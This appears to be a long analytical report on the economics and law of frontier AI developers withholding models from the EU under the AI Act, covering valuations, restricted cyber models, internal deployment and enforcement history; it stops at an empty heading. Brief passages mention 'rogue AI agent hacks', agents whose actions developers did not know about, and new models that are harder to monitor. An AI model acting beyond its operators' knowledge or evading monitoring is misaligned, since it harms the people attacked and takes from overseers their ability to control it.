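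Alphabet and Meta can pay for much of their AI work from advertising revenue, so neither would have to explain a funding gap to lenders if it withheld a model from the EU. Meta's AI sales in the EU are less than 0.3% of its revenue, so withholding Muse Spark would barely affect investors' valuation of the company. But some of the advertising revenue comes from European advertisers, so both companies' freedom to withhold a model depends partly on keeping the rest of their European business.

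Alphabet also earns money by selling computing power to Anthropic. Anthropic owes Google at least $121.3 billion by July 2033, or about $16.5 billion a year. That is at least three times Google's estimated EU revenue from subscriptions and model access. But Google receives this money whether or not it offers Gemini in Europe, so the money does not affect that decision.

### What leaving would do to Anthropic's valuation

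Anthropic sold shares in its IPO at $83 each on 18 November, above its planned range of $70 to $78. Reuters reports that the offering raised $81.31 billion and that a private sale at the same price raised another $26 billion (*Anthropic clinches biggest IPO ever with $81 billion offering*, 2026). The same report puts the company's value at about $1.5 trillion counting stock options and similar rights, or $1.1 trillion without them.

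The higher value is about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. If investors kept paying 22 times revenue, losing the 15% of revenue that comes from the EU would remove $225 billion of value, or about $12 a share. The loss would be $135 billion if the EU share were 9%, and $330 billion if it were 22%. Even the smallest loss is larger than the total Anthropic raised in the share sale and the private placement.

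The same multiple also applies to the costs of complying. A change that reduced worldwide revenue by 5% would remove $75 billion of valuation. Valuation therefore makes both choices look more expensive without changing which is better. It matters more when comparing fines with lost sales, because a fine is paid once and lost sales continue for years. A shareholder would rather Anthropic pay $1.5 billion once than lose $8.3 billion of profit every year.

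The multiple might also change. Investors pay for expected future profits, and fixed costs make profits fall faster than revenue. Suppose they expect Anthropic to have revenue of $300 billion in 2030, fixed costs of $150 billion, and partner fees and marketing costs of 19% of revenue. Its profit would be $93 billion. If it lost 15% of that revenue by leaving the EU, its profit would be $57 billion, or 39% less. If the share price fell in proportion, Anthropic would lose almost $600 billion of value. If it replaced half of the lost profit elsewhere, the fall would be about 20%, or $290 billion.

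The fall could also be smaller if investors expect sales to grow more slowly in Europe than elsewhere, because the EU would then supply less than 15% of the future profits they are paying for. Investors may also welcome faster product launches, or think Anthropic could return to Europe after a few years. But a departure could also lower the multiple if investors took it as a sign that other governments would soon impose similar rules.

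Share prices of AI companies change a lot without any news from Brussels. Anthropic was valued at $965 billion in May, and around the end of September Business Today reported an expected valuation of more than twice that. Seven weeks later the company was worth at least $400 billion less than the expected figure. That gap is larger than the constant-multiple estimate for losing the whole EU market. Managers who watch the share price may find it hard to tell how much of a change European rules have caused.

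### Who the investors are, and what they can decide

Amazon and Google are Anthropic's main long-standing backers. In November 2025, Nvidia agreed to invest up to $10 billion and Microsoft up to $5 billion, according to tportal's *Novi moćan AI savez*. AMD later promised to buy up to $5 billion of Anthropic stock. All five companies also supply Anthropic with chips or computing capacity.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have a direct interest in keeping Claude on sale in Europe, because they sell it through their clouds. If 48% of Anthropic's EU sales go through them and they keep 16 cents per dollar, together they earn about $0.8 billion a year in fees at the third-quarter pace. They also sell computing power and software to the same customers. Google and Microsoft have mixed interests, though, because they might win some of those customers for other models if Claude left the EU market.

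These investors cannot order Anthropic to stay in or leave the EU market. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on ordinary shareholder matters, that a trust without a financial stake can choose the majority of the board, and that the strategic partners mostly hold non-voting shares. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must weigh its shareholders' profits against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly, so its board could accept a less profitable choice in Europe, such as complying with a costly rule or withholding a model it considered unsafe.

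Suppliers have more influence through their contracts than through their shares. Amazon could not vote against a departure from Europe, but Broadcom's revenue conditions would make leaving more expensive. Lenders can also ask for higher interest. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one step below the level many cautious investors require.

Microsoft held a stake in OpenAI worth about $135 billion in late 2025. Other investors include the Japanese technology group SoftBank, Nvidia, the asset manager Fidelity and MGX. Microsoft has a large European business and sells OpenAI's models there, so it would lose sales if OpenAI withdrew. MGX has no comparable sales in Europe, so a withdrawal would affect it only through the value of its OpenAI shares.

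Some of Anthropic's new shareholders are European. Interactive Brokers (2026) offered the shares to private investors in eight EU countries and Norway, under the EU's rules on public share offers. Those rules govern what a company must tell investors but do not let the Commission block a share sale over a breach of the AI Act. Anthropic could have raised the money without these buyers, since investors sought several times the number of shares on offer.

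### European rules among the risks to investors

About 80 pages of Anthropic's prospectus describe what could harm the company. According to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*, the company warns there that AI laws are changing quickly in many jurisdictions, making it uncertain how it can develop and sell its models. That warning covers EU rules without singling them out. The examples of government action that Reuters describes from the prospectus are all American, including the Pentagon's designation and the export restrictions of June 2026.

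Financial Express listed nine risks that every investor should know about, including the Pentagon dispute, the shortage of compute and the concentration of chip factories in Taiwan. EU regulation was not on the list. A journalist's choice is weak evidence of how much a risk matters. A penalty under the AI Act could have made EU regulation more prominent, but by November the Commission had sent questions without imposing one.

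How much priority investors give EU rules may also reflect the size of the fines. Anthropic's maximum fine for 2026, about $138 million, equals less than one cent per $83 share, and the maximum for 2027 equals about eight cents. Only an order keeping Claude off the EU market for a long time could cost shareholders several dollars a share, and the Commission has never issued such an order against a general-purpose model.

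## Withheld models and Europe's dependence on foreign AI

The EU can't bar a model from its market if the developer isn't selling it there. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI limited their strongest cybersecurity tools to selected users, and the EU negotiated for months to get access to one of them. Excluding a developer would also hurt its European customers. By rough estimates, shutting out Anthropic alone would cost the EU $2 billion to $3 billion a year, and shutting out all four developers would cost $34 billion to $62 billion, more than they earn from AI there.

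### The restricted releases of 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that the company decided not to sell it openly. Instead, it gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the recipients were 12 American technology companies, including Apple, Microsoft and Amazon, and 40 other organisations that Anthropic did not name.

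POLITICO spoke to eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe. Only Germany's confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, but it had not been able to test the model. Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates new models, had already tested it.

Market size evidently did not decide who got access, since Britain's economy is less than a fifth the size of the EU's. Rzeczpospolita's *UE walczy o Mythosa. Amerykanie odcięli Europę od cybertarczy AI* reported that in late May three large Japanese banks were about to receive Mythos with the US Treasury secretary's approval, while European banks were still waiting. It also cited experts who suggested that Washington feared leaks and that the Pentagon knew little about the EU's AI Office. Trust and good relations with the US government seem to have mattered more than sales.

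The Commission began by putting public pressure on Anthropic. On 7 May its spokesman Thomas Regnier said Anthropic had to be transparent and reduce the risks from its services. The Commission also signalled that it could demand access once its new powers took effect in August, according to Report's *ЕК усиливает давление на Anthropic из-за отсутствия доступа к ИИ Mythos* (2026). Four days later Regnier praised OpenAI for offering access to its new model without being asked, as tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima* reported.

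In late May Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including what access to EU systems Anthropic would get in return, according to Info.sk's *Anthropic ponúkol EÚ prístup k svojmu obávanému AI modelu Mythos* (2026). The talks lasted all summer, and US export restrictions complicated them.

On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, a newer version. Selected partners had received it three months earlier, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, the latest version at the time. An unnamed source in Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) said the British institute did not get it either. EU rules were therefore probably not the reason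 ENISA didn't get it.

OpenAI restricted only some capabilities of GPT-6 Astra, which it began releasing in September. The version on general sale refuses advanced cybersecurity requests. Axios reported that month that only a small group of testers gets the full capabilities. ENISA was also testing Astra by 11 September, according to BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026).

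Europe still gained something from the models it could not use. If Microsoft or Apple fixes a flaw that Mythos found, European customers receive the update too. But that does not help a German bank find flaws in software it wrote itself.

The Commission can hardly treat a restricted release as a breach. According to Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models*, EU guidance on systemic risk suggests limiting a dangerous model to vetted users and widening access in stages. A developer can therefore withhold a model from Europe and present this as a safety measure.

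### Models that developers use themselves

Developers also use models internally, either before release or without ever releasing them. The legal commentary *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025, updated May 2026) notes that OpenAI used GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. The commentary also cites a report by the research group METR, which found that in early 2026 developers' internal models were on average about two months ahead of their public ones.

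AI research is an increasingly important use of AI models. OpenAI aimed to build an automated research intern by September 2026 and said that month that it had succeeded, by its own measurements. Anthropic said that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February, although these figures are based on ratings made by Anthropic's own models.

A model that speeds up research can be valuable to its developer without earning any revenue. If the model has no customers, threatening to block its sale in Europe achieves nothing.

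### Whether internal use counts as placing a model on the market

The AI Act applies to general-purpose models that a provider places on the EU market. It also covers AI systems, meaning models combined with the software and tools people need to use them. A system is covered even if the provider only puts it into service, which includes supplying it "for own use in the Union". The Act has no such provision for models, so on a narrow reading it does not cover a model that never leaves the company.

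Pistillo considers a broader reading more persuasive. It relies on recital 97, one of the explanatory passages that precede the Act's articles, and works as follows:

1. The developer connects its model to computers, code and data so that employees can use it. The result is an AI system.
2. Employees in the EU start using the system, so the developer has put it into service there.
3. Recital 97 says that a model built into its provider's own system counts as placed on the market once the system is in service.
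4. The duties for general-purpose models then apply.

The recital exempts models used for purely internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. But models with systemic risk "should always be subject to the relevant obligations", according to the text reproduced by Mishcon de Reya. The most advanced models generally fall into that category, so the exemption is of little use to the four developers.

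Two research exemptions could still apply. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model before the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models that a developer builds and uses solely for scientific research and development.

Pistillo argues that the exception in Article 2(6) is narrow because the Act treats scientific research differently from research aimed at a product. To show where the line might be, Pistillo uses the EU's chemicals regulation, which defines scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year. By analogy, the exception could cover a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study the fault, but would not cover a model that helps build the next version of Claude. Pistillo concedes that the analogy has limits, since some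 scientific projects are enormous and pure research can end up in a product.

The argument is weaker on location. If only employees in San Francisco use the model, the developer has not put it into service in the EU. The Act also covers systems outside the EU if their output is used there, for example when a developer sends research results to its European office. But a developer could keep both the model and its results from European staff. The argument also depends heavily on a recital, which can help interpret an article but cannot override it.

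Lawyers have therefore reached different conclusions. In April, CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* called it unclear whether the Act covers a model that is unavailable to Europeans but is used to hack software in Europe. CMS thought Anthropic could probably rely on the exception for work done before a model reaches the market. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope, while Pistillo calls the question open.

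It matters less for models that a developer eventually sells in the EU. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model's life as starting with its main training run and count every later version the developer makes from that run as the same model. The duties on systemic risk apply throughout the model's life. If OpenAI sells Astra in the EU, the duties should also cover the version with full cybersecurity capabilities. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

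Giving a European agency access to a model could also have legal consequences, because supplying a model in the course of a commercial activity can count as placing it on the market, even if it is free of charge. The Commission could argue that Anthropic placed Mythos 5 on the market by supplying it to ENISA. If it did, other developers would have a reason to refuse requests for access.

Stan (2026) writes in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission's new powers include evaluating models before release. If a developer refused access to an internal model that the Act covers, ordering its withdrawal from the market would achieve nothing. The Commission could still fine the developer and collect the fine from money that European customers owe the developer for other models. The EU's influence over withheld models therefore depends largely on the developer's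 sales of other models in Europe.

### What European firms and public bodies would lose

About 20% of EU companies used AI in 2025, according to Eurostat figures cited by OpenAI. Over the previous year, the share rose from 41% to 55% among large companies and from 11% to just over 17% among small ones. OpenAI also cites a European Investment Bank study that found AI had raised labour productivity by about 4%. The estimate below applies that gain only to organisations that use AI.

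Businesses produce roughly four-fifths of the EU's $19.4 trillion GDP, which is about $15.5 trillion. Companies that use AI make up 20% of all companies. If they also produce 20% of business output, a 4% gain is worth $124 billion a year. Their share of output is probably higher, because large companies use AI more often and account for about half of business output. If it is 40%, the gain is worth $248 billion a year.

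There are no comparable adoption figures for public bodies. If 17% of their work benefits from AI, in line with small companies, and the gain is again 4%, AI is worth another $26 billion. The total for the EU is then $150 billion to $275 billion a year.

Only part of that depends on the four developers, because Eurostat counts every kind of AI, including image recognition. Most customers who lost a model would also switch to another. The table compares excluding one developer with excluding all four.

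| | Anthropic excluded | All four excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly gain from AI in the EU | $150–275 billion | $150–275 billion |
| Part that depends on the excluded models | 25% | 75% |
| Part of that gain lost after switching | 5% | 30% |
| Yearly loss to the EU | $2–3 billion | $34–62 billion |
| Developers' yearly EU revenue from AI | $10 billion | $19–27 billion |

The percentages in the second and third rows are assumptions. The losses after switching differ so much because a company that loses Claude can switch to ChatGPT or Gemini, but a company that loses all three has to use a weaker model.

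Switching also has a one-off cost. Deutsche Telekom, for example, is introducing ChatGPT across the company and developing services for its customers with OpenAI. If it lost access, it would have to rebuild and retest those services. If switching cost Anthropic's European customers six months of fees, they would spend about $5 billion. The EU's loss in the first year would then be $7 billion to $8 billion, close to the $8.3 billion of yearly profit that Anthropic would lose if it couldn't reduce its computing costs.

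The yearly loss is likely to grow as more companies use AI. The 4% gain comes from earlier, weaker models, and the estimate leaves out the value of AI to consumers. But companies that adopt AI may be better managed than others, in which case AI accounts for less of their productivity than it seems.

### Mistral and open-weight models

Europe's best-known alternative is Mistral, a French developer that sells some models and publishes others as open weights, which anyone can download and run. It has far less money than its American competitors. Mistral raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, mostly from the Dutch chip-equipment maker ASML, whereas Anthropic raised $81 billion in a share sale in November 2026.

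The strongest open-weight models are Chinese. On the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, Claude Opus 5.5 led with 58 points in late September 2026. Xiaomi reported 46.3 points for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro, ahead of GLM-5.3 with 45 and Kimi K3 with 44. No Mistral model was among the top three open-weight models.

A 12-point gap may not mean a long delay, since the leading score rose five points that month. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. That estimate is more than a year old, and a model can do well on tests without being equally useful at work.

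How much the gap matters depends on the task. A slightly older model can summarise a contract or translate a letter almost as well, but a software company that relies on AI to write complex programs would lose more. If open-weight models were good enough to halve the loss after switching, from 30% to 15%, excluding all four developers would cost the EU $17 billion to $31 billion a year.

Open-weight models also protect European companies against losing access, because a developer cannot switch off a copy that a customer runs on its own computers. But the customer needs computing capacity, and American cloud companies supply much of it. The Brussels think tank CEPS (2026) warns that the spread of open-weight models could make Europe more vulnerable to serious cyberattacks. It also describes a better outcome, in which the developers of these models adopt safer practices to protect their reputation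 and market access, and the EU uses trade to influence those practices.

EU rules could make these open-weight models harder to use. According to the European Commission (2025), if a developer clearly excludes the EU market, a European company that builds the model into its own product there becomes the provider and takes on its duties. Strict enforcement against open-weight models would therefore leave Europe with fewer alternatives if the EU excluded an American developer.

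### When a threat to exclude is credible

A developer will take a threat of exclusion seriously only if it believes the Commission would accept the damage to Europe. The threat was not useful in the dispute over Mythos, because the Commission wanted access to the model. In May 2026, The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model* reported that the Commission had not used its power to classify Mythos as a systemic risk. According to Rzeczpospolita, the Commission feared that classifying it would end the talks.

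The EU's threat to shut a developer out of its market is more credible when that developer sells widely in Europe and is the only one breaking the rules. If only Anthropic refused to comply, its customers could switch to competitors, and the yearly cost to the EU would be small compared with what Anthropic would lose. If all four developers refused to follow the same rule, the Commission would have to either give in or cut off most of Europe's supply of advanced AI. The EU is therefore in the weakest position when enforcing a rule that every developer finds too expensive.

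Such a joint refusal would be hard to maintain. If three developers left, the fourth could comply and win many of their customers. An agreement to leave together could also break EU competition law. A US export control could cut off EU access to all four developers' models without any agreement, but then the developers could not restore access by complying with EU rules.

The Commission can also choose penalties that do less damage in Europe. The next table compares four such penalties, using Anthropic's third-quarter 2026 revenue and the earlier assumption that a tenth of its EU revenue depends on the newest model.

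| Measure | Loss to Anthropic | Loss to the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine in 2027 | $1.5 billion | No direct loss |
| Newest model excluded for two months | $0.2 billion of revenue | Some customers use an older or competing model |
| All models excluded for two months | $1.7 billion of revenue | Disruption, and switching costs for some customers |
| All models excluded for a year | $10 billion of revenue | $7–8 billion, including switching costs |

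A smaller penalty can deter a developer more if the developer thinks it is more likely to be imposed. A 5% chance of losing all European sales for a year costs Anthropic about $0.4 billion in expected profit, while a 50% chance of a $1.5 billion fine has an expected cost of $0.75 billion. A fine would also bring money into the EU budget, although the US government might retaliate against European exporters.

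Delaying one product is a more believable threat than excluding every model. The Commission can lift the restriction as soon as the developer corrects the breach, and customers can keep their existing systems in the meantime.

These measures are probably enough to enforce duties such as documentation and testing, which cost Anthropic tens of millions of dollars a year. The measures are too weak to enforce a rule that would cut its worldwide profit by 5%, because complying would cost it more each year than the maximum fine for 2027. The Commission might then accept the drawbacks of excluding one developer to convince the others that it would exclude them too.

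Developers cannot withhold their best models for long without losing revenue. Anthropic earns most of its revenue from recent models and needs that money to pay its suppliers. Using a model for research helps pay those bills only if it leads to products the company can sell. A developer could still keep its newest model for internal use for several months and sell the previous one, as long as its competitors did the same.

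Better European models would make exclusion less harmful to the EU, but they would also take sales from American developers. If Mistral won a third of Anthropic's European sales, the EU's share of Anthropic's revenue would fall from 15% to about 10.5%. If EU rules then cost Anthropic 5% of its worldwide profit and it could replace half of its European profit elsewhere, leaving would cost it about 5.3% of its worldwide profit. Complying would cost about as much, at 5% plus staff and paperwork.

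## How developers have responded to EU rules so far

None of the four developers has left the EU market because of its rules. They have launched some products there late, mostly because of data-protection law, but this has become rarer. Meta has held back the most and is the only one that refused to sign the Code of Practice. That fits the break-even reasoning, since Meta earns the least from AI directly, but one company is weak evidence. The AI Act itself has had little time to affect launches, and by late November 2026 the Commission had announced no penalty under it.

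### Altman's threat to leave

In May 2023, Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the AI Act but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. The European Parliament was then drafting new duties for general-purpose models, and Altman thought the draft went too far. Thierry Breton, the commissioner for the internal market, publicly likened such warnings to blackmail. Two days after his remark in London, Altman wrote on Twitter that OpenAI had no plans to leave, and the company never withheld any product or feature from the EU over the draft.

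The episode is weak evidence of what compliance would have cost. Legislators could still change the text, so OpenAI might have won concessions by threatening to leave, and it had almost nothing to lose by trying. Altman may have withdrawn the threat because staying in the EU was more profitable than leaving, even under the draft, or because the threat had annoyed the people he wanted to persuade.

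Developers have since tried to shape EU rules without threatening to leave. After the hacking incidents of 2026, Google DeepMind and Anthropic argued for industry-led safety standards, according to MLex's *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*. If lobbying makes a rule cheaper to follow, a developer gains without giving up any sales. Describing a developer's options as complying, leaving or breaking the rules omits this possibility.

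### Late launches

The table lists the best-known products that reached the EU late or not at all. Delays are measured from the first public launch elsewhere, usually in the United States.

| Product | First launch | EU launch | Delay | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Bard chatbot | March 2023 | July 2023 | 16 weeks | Data-protection law |
| Claude web app | July 2023 | May 2024 | 10 months | Unclear |
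| Meta AI assistant | September 2023 | March 2025 | 18 months | Data-protection law |
| Multimodal Llama 3.2 models | September 2024 | None, because the licence excludes the EU | – | Data-protection law |
| OpenAI's Sora video generator | December 2024 | February 2025 | 12 weeks | Unclear |

Google planned to launch Bard in the EU in June 2023, but the Irish Data Protection Commission, which supervises Google's handling of personal data in the EU, objected that the company had not given it enough information about privacy. Google launched it a month later with more explanations and controls for users, and agreed to report to the regulator after three months.

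The reason for Claude's late arrival is harder to establish. Privacy law may have played a part, but Anthropic was also a small company with little staff and computing capacity to spare. Its business customers waited less than consumers did. When Claude 3 Opus came out in March 2024, software developers in the EU got access on the same day as Americans, while consumers there waited 71 days to use it in the web app. These figures come from *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, a 2026 report by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation.

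That 71-day delay cost Anthropic little. Its 2024 revenue was $390 million. If subscriptions made up 17% of that, as they did in 2025, and the EU supplied 15% of subscription revenue, European subscriptions brought in about $10 million over the full year, or about $2 million over 71 days. In the third quarter of 2026, delaying the newest model in the EU would have cost Anthropic an estimated $17 million to $85 million a month. A developer in that position has a much stronger reason to finish its European paperwork before the launch.

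### ChatGPT's suspension in Italy

At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country. The company restored it four weeks later, after adding privacy notices, an age check and a form for Europeans to object to the use of their data for training.

OpenAI therefore chose to comply when it could have stayed out of Italy. Italy produces about 12% of the EU's GDP, so it would supply about 2% of OpenAI's revenue (12% of the EU's 16% share on the central estimate). If only Italian sales were at stake, OpenAI must have expected the changes to cost less than about 2% of its worldwide profit. But European privacy regulators set up a joint task force on ChatGPT during the suspension, so OpenAI had reason to fear losing other countries too and might have accepted a higher cost.

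Italy's privacy regulator also fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024. A Rome court overturned the fine in early 2026 on procedural grounds, according to the AI news site ActuIA. Ireland's regulator had become OpenAI's lead authority in February 2024, so the Italian regulator no longer had jurisdiction. A company can change which privacy regulator supervises it by changing where in the EU it is established. It can't do this under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, because the Commission enforces them for the whole EU.

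### Meta's multimodal Llama models

In July 2024 Meta announced that it would not release its upcoming multimodal Llama models in the EU. Multimodal models can process images or sound as well as text. Meta called the regulatory environment unpredictable. Its main concern was whether privacy law allowed it to train on what Europeans post on Facebook and Instagram. A month earlier it had paused this training at the Irish regulator's request.

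Meta carried out the decision through the Llama 3.2 licence, which grants no rights to the multimodal models to people who live in the EU or companies with their principal place of business there. End users are exempt, so someone in France may use an American app that contains the model, but a French start-up may not build such an app. The text-only models remained available to everyone. Meta kept the exclusion for Llama 4 in April 2025, and because every Llama 4 model can process images, the licence gave EU developers no rights to any of them.

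The text of privacy law cannot fully explain why Meta withheld its multimodal models from the EU. ITPro's *Meta won't release multimodal AI models in Europe* pointed out that Meta planned to release them in the United Kingdom, which has similar data-protection law. Meta must have expected the regulators to behave differently, or have wanted to put pressure on the EU. When it announced the decision, Meta was publicly arguing for permission to train on European posts. It resumed that training in May 2025, after a German court refused to block it.

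Withholding Llama from the EU cost Meta almost no revenue, because it gave the models away. Meta did lose some influence among European software developers, who could switch to other open-weight models.

Meta has made similar choices in its home market. In autumn 2024 it planned to test facial recognition to verify users' identity, but left out the EU, the UK, Texas and Illinois, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). It was still talking to regulators in all four places. Texas has a larger economy than most EU countries, so a company may leave out even a large market when a single feature carries legal risk there.

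### How common delays are

The GovAI report covers 375 language model releases by the four developers between June 2018 and May 2026. It found that they delayed or withheld 11% of releases (about 41) in the EU and 7% (about 26) in the UK. Meta had the highest rates, at about 26% in the EU and 15% in the UK, so the combined EU rate for the other three companies must have been below 11%.

Developers delayed about 15 more launches in the EU than in the UK, even though the EU's economy is more than five times as large. GovAI's researchers attribute the difference to stricter enforcement of privacy law in the EU and to slower guidance on how the law applies to language models. Greater legal risk can therefore delay a launch even in a large market.

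The researchers tried to identify the main cause of 68 cases, apparently counting the EU and the UK separately. They attributed 56 to regulation and nine to other causes, such as limited computing capacity, missing language support or unfinished products. They relied on public sources and call their attributions tentative. The count of 56 may be too high, because a company that can blame a regulator has little reason to announce that it lacks computing capacity.

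Data protection accounts for most of the regulatory cases. The report found no strong evidence that the AI Act had delayed or blocked a release, but the Act's duties for general-purpose models applied only in the last ten months of the period, and the Commission could not yet enforce them.

The AI Act features more prominently in public explanations for late launches. Euronews (2026) reported that companies increasingly name EU rules as the main reason for these delays, and listed the AI Act among the laws they cite most. In 2024, Taylor Wessing linked OpenAI's delays to the AI Act, Meta's to the GDPR and Apple's to the Digital Markets Act. But none of the AI Act's requirements applied before February 2025, so at most OpenAI was preparing for them.

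In January 2025, Fortune (2025) listed Sora among the AI products that European law had held up, along with Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot. Sora was also unavailable in the UK, which has no AI Act, so the Act cannot be the whole explanation. The link to EU law is clearer for Apple, which said in June 2024 that it would hold back its AI features because the Digital Markets Act might force it to open its devices to competitors. It released them in the EU in spring 2025.

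Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, the GovAI researchers found no publicly released model that a developer had delayed or withheld in the EU. That period includes the April launch of Muse Spark, which Meta could have kept out of Europe at little cost. The researchers suggest that developers now have better compliance teams, more reason to sell widely and clearer rules to follow. No comparable count covers the months since August, when the Commission gained powers to enforce the AI Act.

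The exceptions in 2026 were models for selected users, such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Cyber, which most Americans could not use either. KFGO reported that in May, while Anthropic was still negotiating over access to Mythos, OpenAI's head of government partnerships, the former British finance minister George Osborne, wrote to the Commission and the member states to offer access to OpenAI's defensive tools.

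### Who signed the Code of Practice

The EU published the Code of Practice on 10 July 2025, about three weeks before the duties for general-purpose models took effect. Its three chapters cover transparency, copyright, and safety and security, and the last applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral among the signatories.

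Google signed the Code with reservations. Kent Walker, its president of global affairs, warned that the Act and the Code could slow AI in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. xAI criticised the copyright rules as overreach and signed only the safety chapter, so it has to show in some other way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright. These complaints fit the idea that copyright is the costliest part of the Act for developers.

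Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, argued that the Code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. He also said it would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe and harm European companies that wanted to build on them. Kaplan pointed out that dozens of large European companies had asked the Commission to pause the Act.

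Meta refused to sign the Code, but the Act still applies to it, and it has published the required summary of training content for Muse Spark. By not signing, Meta gave up an easy way to prove compliance and a possible reduction in any fine. The Commission had also indicated that companies outside the Code could expect more requests for information. However, Meta avoided commitments that it considered stricter than the law.

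The Code probably required little that the three developers who signed it weren't already doing or planning to do. Their signatures therefore don't show whether they would accept a rule that made their models worse or more expensive.

A separate code, on labelling AI-generated content, had over 180 signatories by August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). By then the EU had postponed the Act's rules on high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028. This gave companies that build such systems more time without their having to withhold anything from the EU market, but the postponement did not apply to the duties for general-purpose models.

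### The Commission's requests and the replies

OpenAI and Anthropic cooperated with the Commission before it could compel them to. Officials said on 31 July 2026 that both companies had told the Commission about their hacking incidents before making the incidents public (Reuters, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, 2026).

The first formal requests for information followed in late August. Two dates have been reported for them, but the 29th is almost certainly wrong, because Borak (2026) reported on the 26th, in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, that companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them. The recipients included Chinese companies, according to Arab48. Virkkunen announced the requests but did not name the recipients, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler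 leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

The requests were probably binding, though this is not entirely clear. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, writes that they were titled "Simple request for information". According to Mondaq, companies do not have to answer a simple request about an AI system, although the Commission can fine them for a misleading answer. For general-purpose models, however, the Act lets the Commission require documents and fine a provider that fails to supply them.

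Some of the requests concerned summaries of training data. By 7 August, five days after enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 published summaries and thought another 20 were missing, about a third of the total it expected (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). Some providers may not have known the duty applied to them, while others may have feared lawsuits from authors or expected no penalty.

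On 11 September, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier told providers to get their models under control and said that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. No recall followed, but Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission had not previously mentioned one in connection with specific incidents.

In October, the Commission named OpenAI and Anthropic for the first time as recipients of its requests for information, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Virkkunen said at the time that a company that calls its own system very dangerous should not put it on the market. The Commission might welcome a developer's decision to withhold such a model from the EU, even though the threat of exclusion is supposed to make withholding costly. In mid-October, Hardwareluxx's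 *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* reported that the Commission had found no breach and imposed no sanction.

According to ECO, Virkkunen told reporters that the companies had answered the August requests by early November and that the AI Office was analysing the replies. She added that developers sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. The follow-up questions of 6 November to OpenAI and Anthropic also covered changes to their safety practices and reports that new models are harder to monitor, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

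Several campaign groups and two members of the European Parliament urged EU leaders in November to take every available step, up to fines and removal from the market. In their letter, which Uuk summarises, they objected that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. The replies to the August requests have the same weakness, because a reply shows that a developer wants to stay on good terms with the Commission but not that its models are safe.

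### Changes to products outside Europe

Cases of a developer changing its model for everyone because of EU rules are hard to find. In April 2023, three days before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI gave users worldwide a setting that kept their conversations out of training. The timing suggests a connection, but Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, denied that Italy's order against ChatGPT was the reason.

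The AI Act has had a clearer effect on what developers publish. An American author or a Japanese journalist can also read a training-data summary written for the EU, so some of the benefits of EU rules reach people elsewhere without any change to the model.

Since August 2026, developers have also had to put machine-readable marks in content their systems generate for Europeans. Marking all content may be simpler than checking where each user lives. If customers outside Europe don't mind the marks, marking all content would be a Brussels effect that barely reduces worldwide profit.

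The absence of known cases suggests that product changes have so far cost developers only a small share of their worldwide profit, and the break-even share depends most on the size of that loss. But developers rarely explain what they leave out of their training data, and a copyright policy could change a model without anyone outside the company noticing.

### How well the record fits the break-even reasoning

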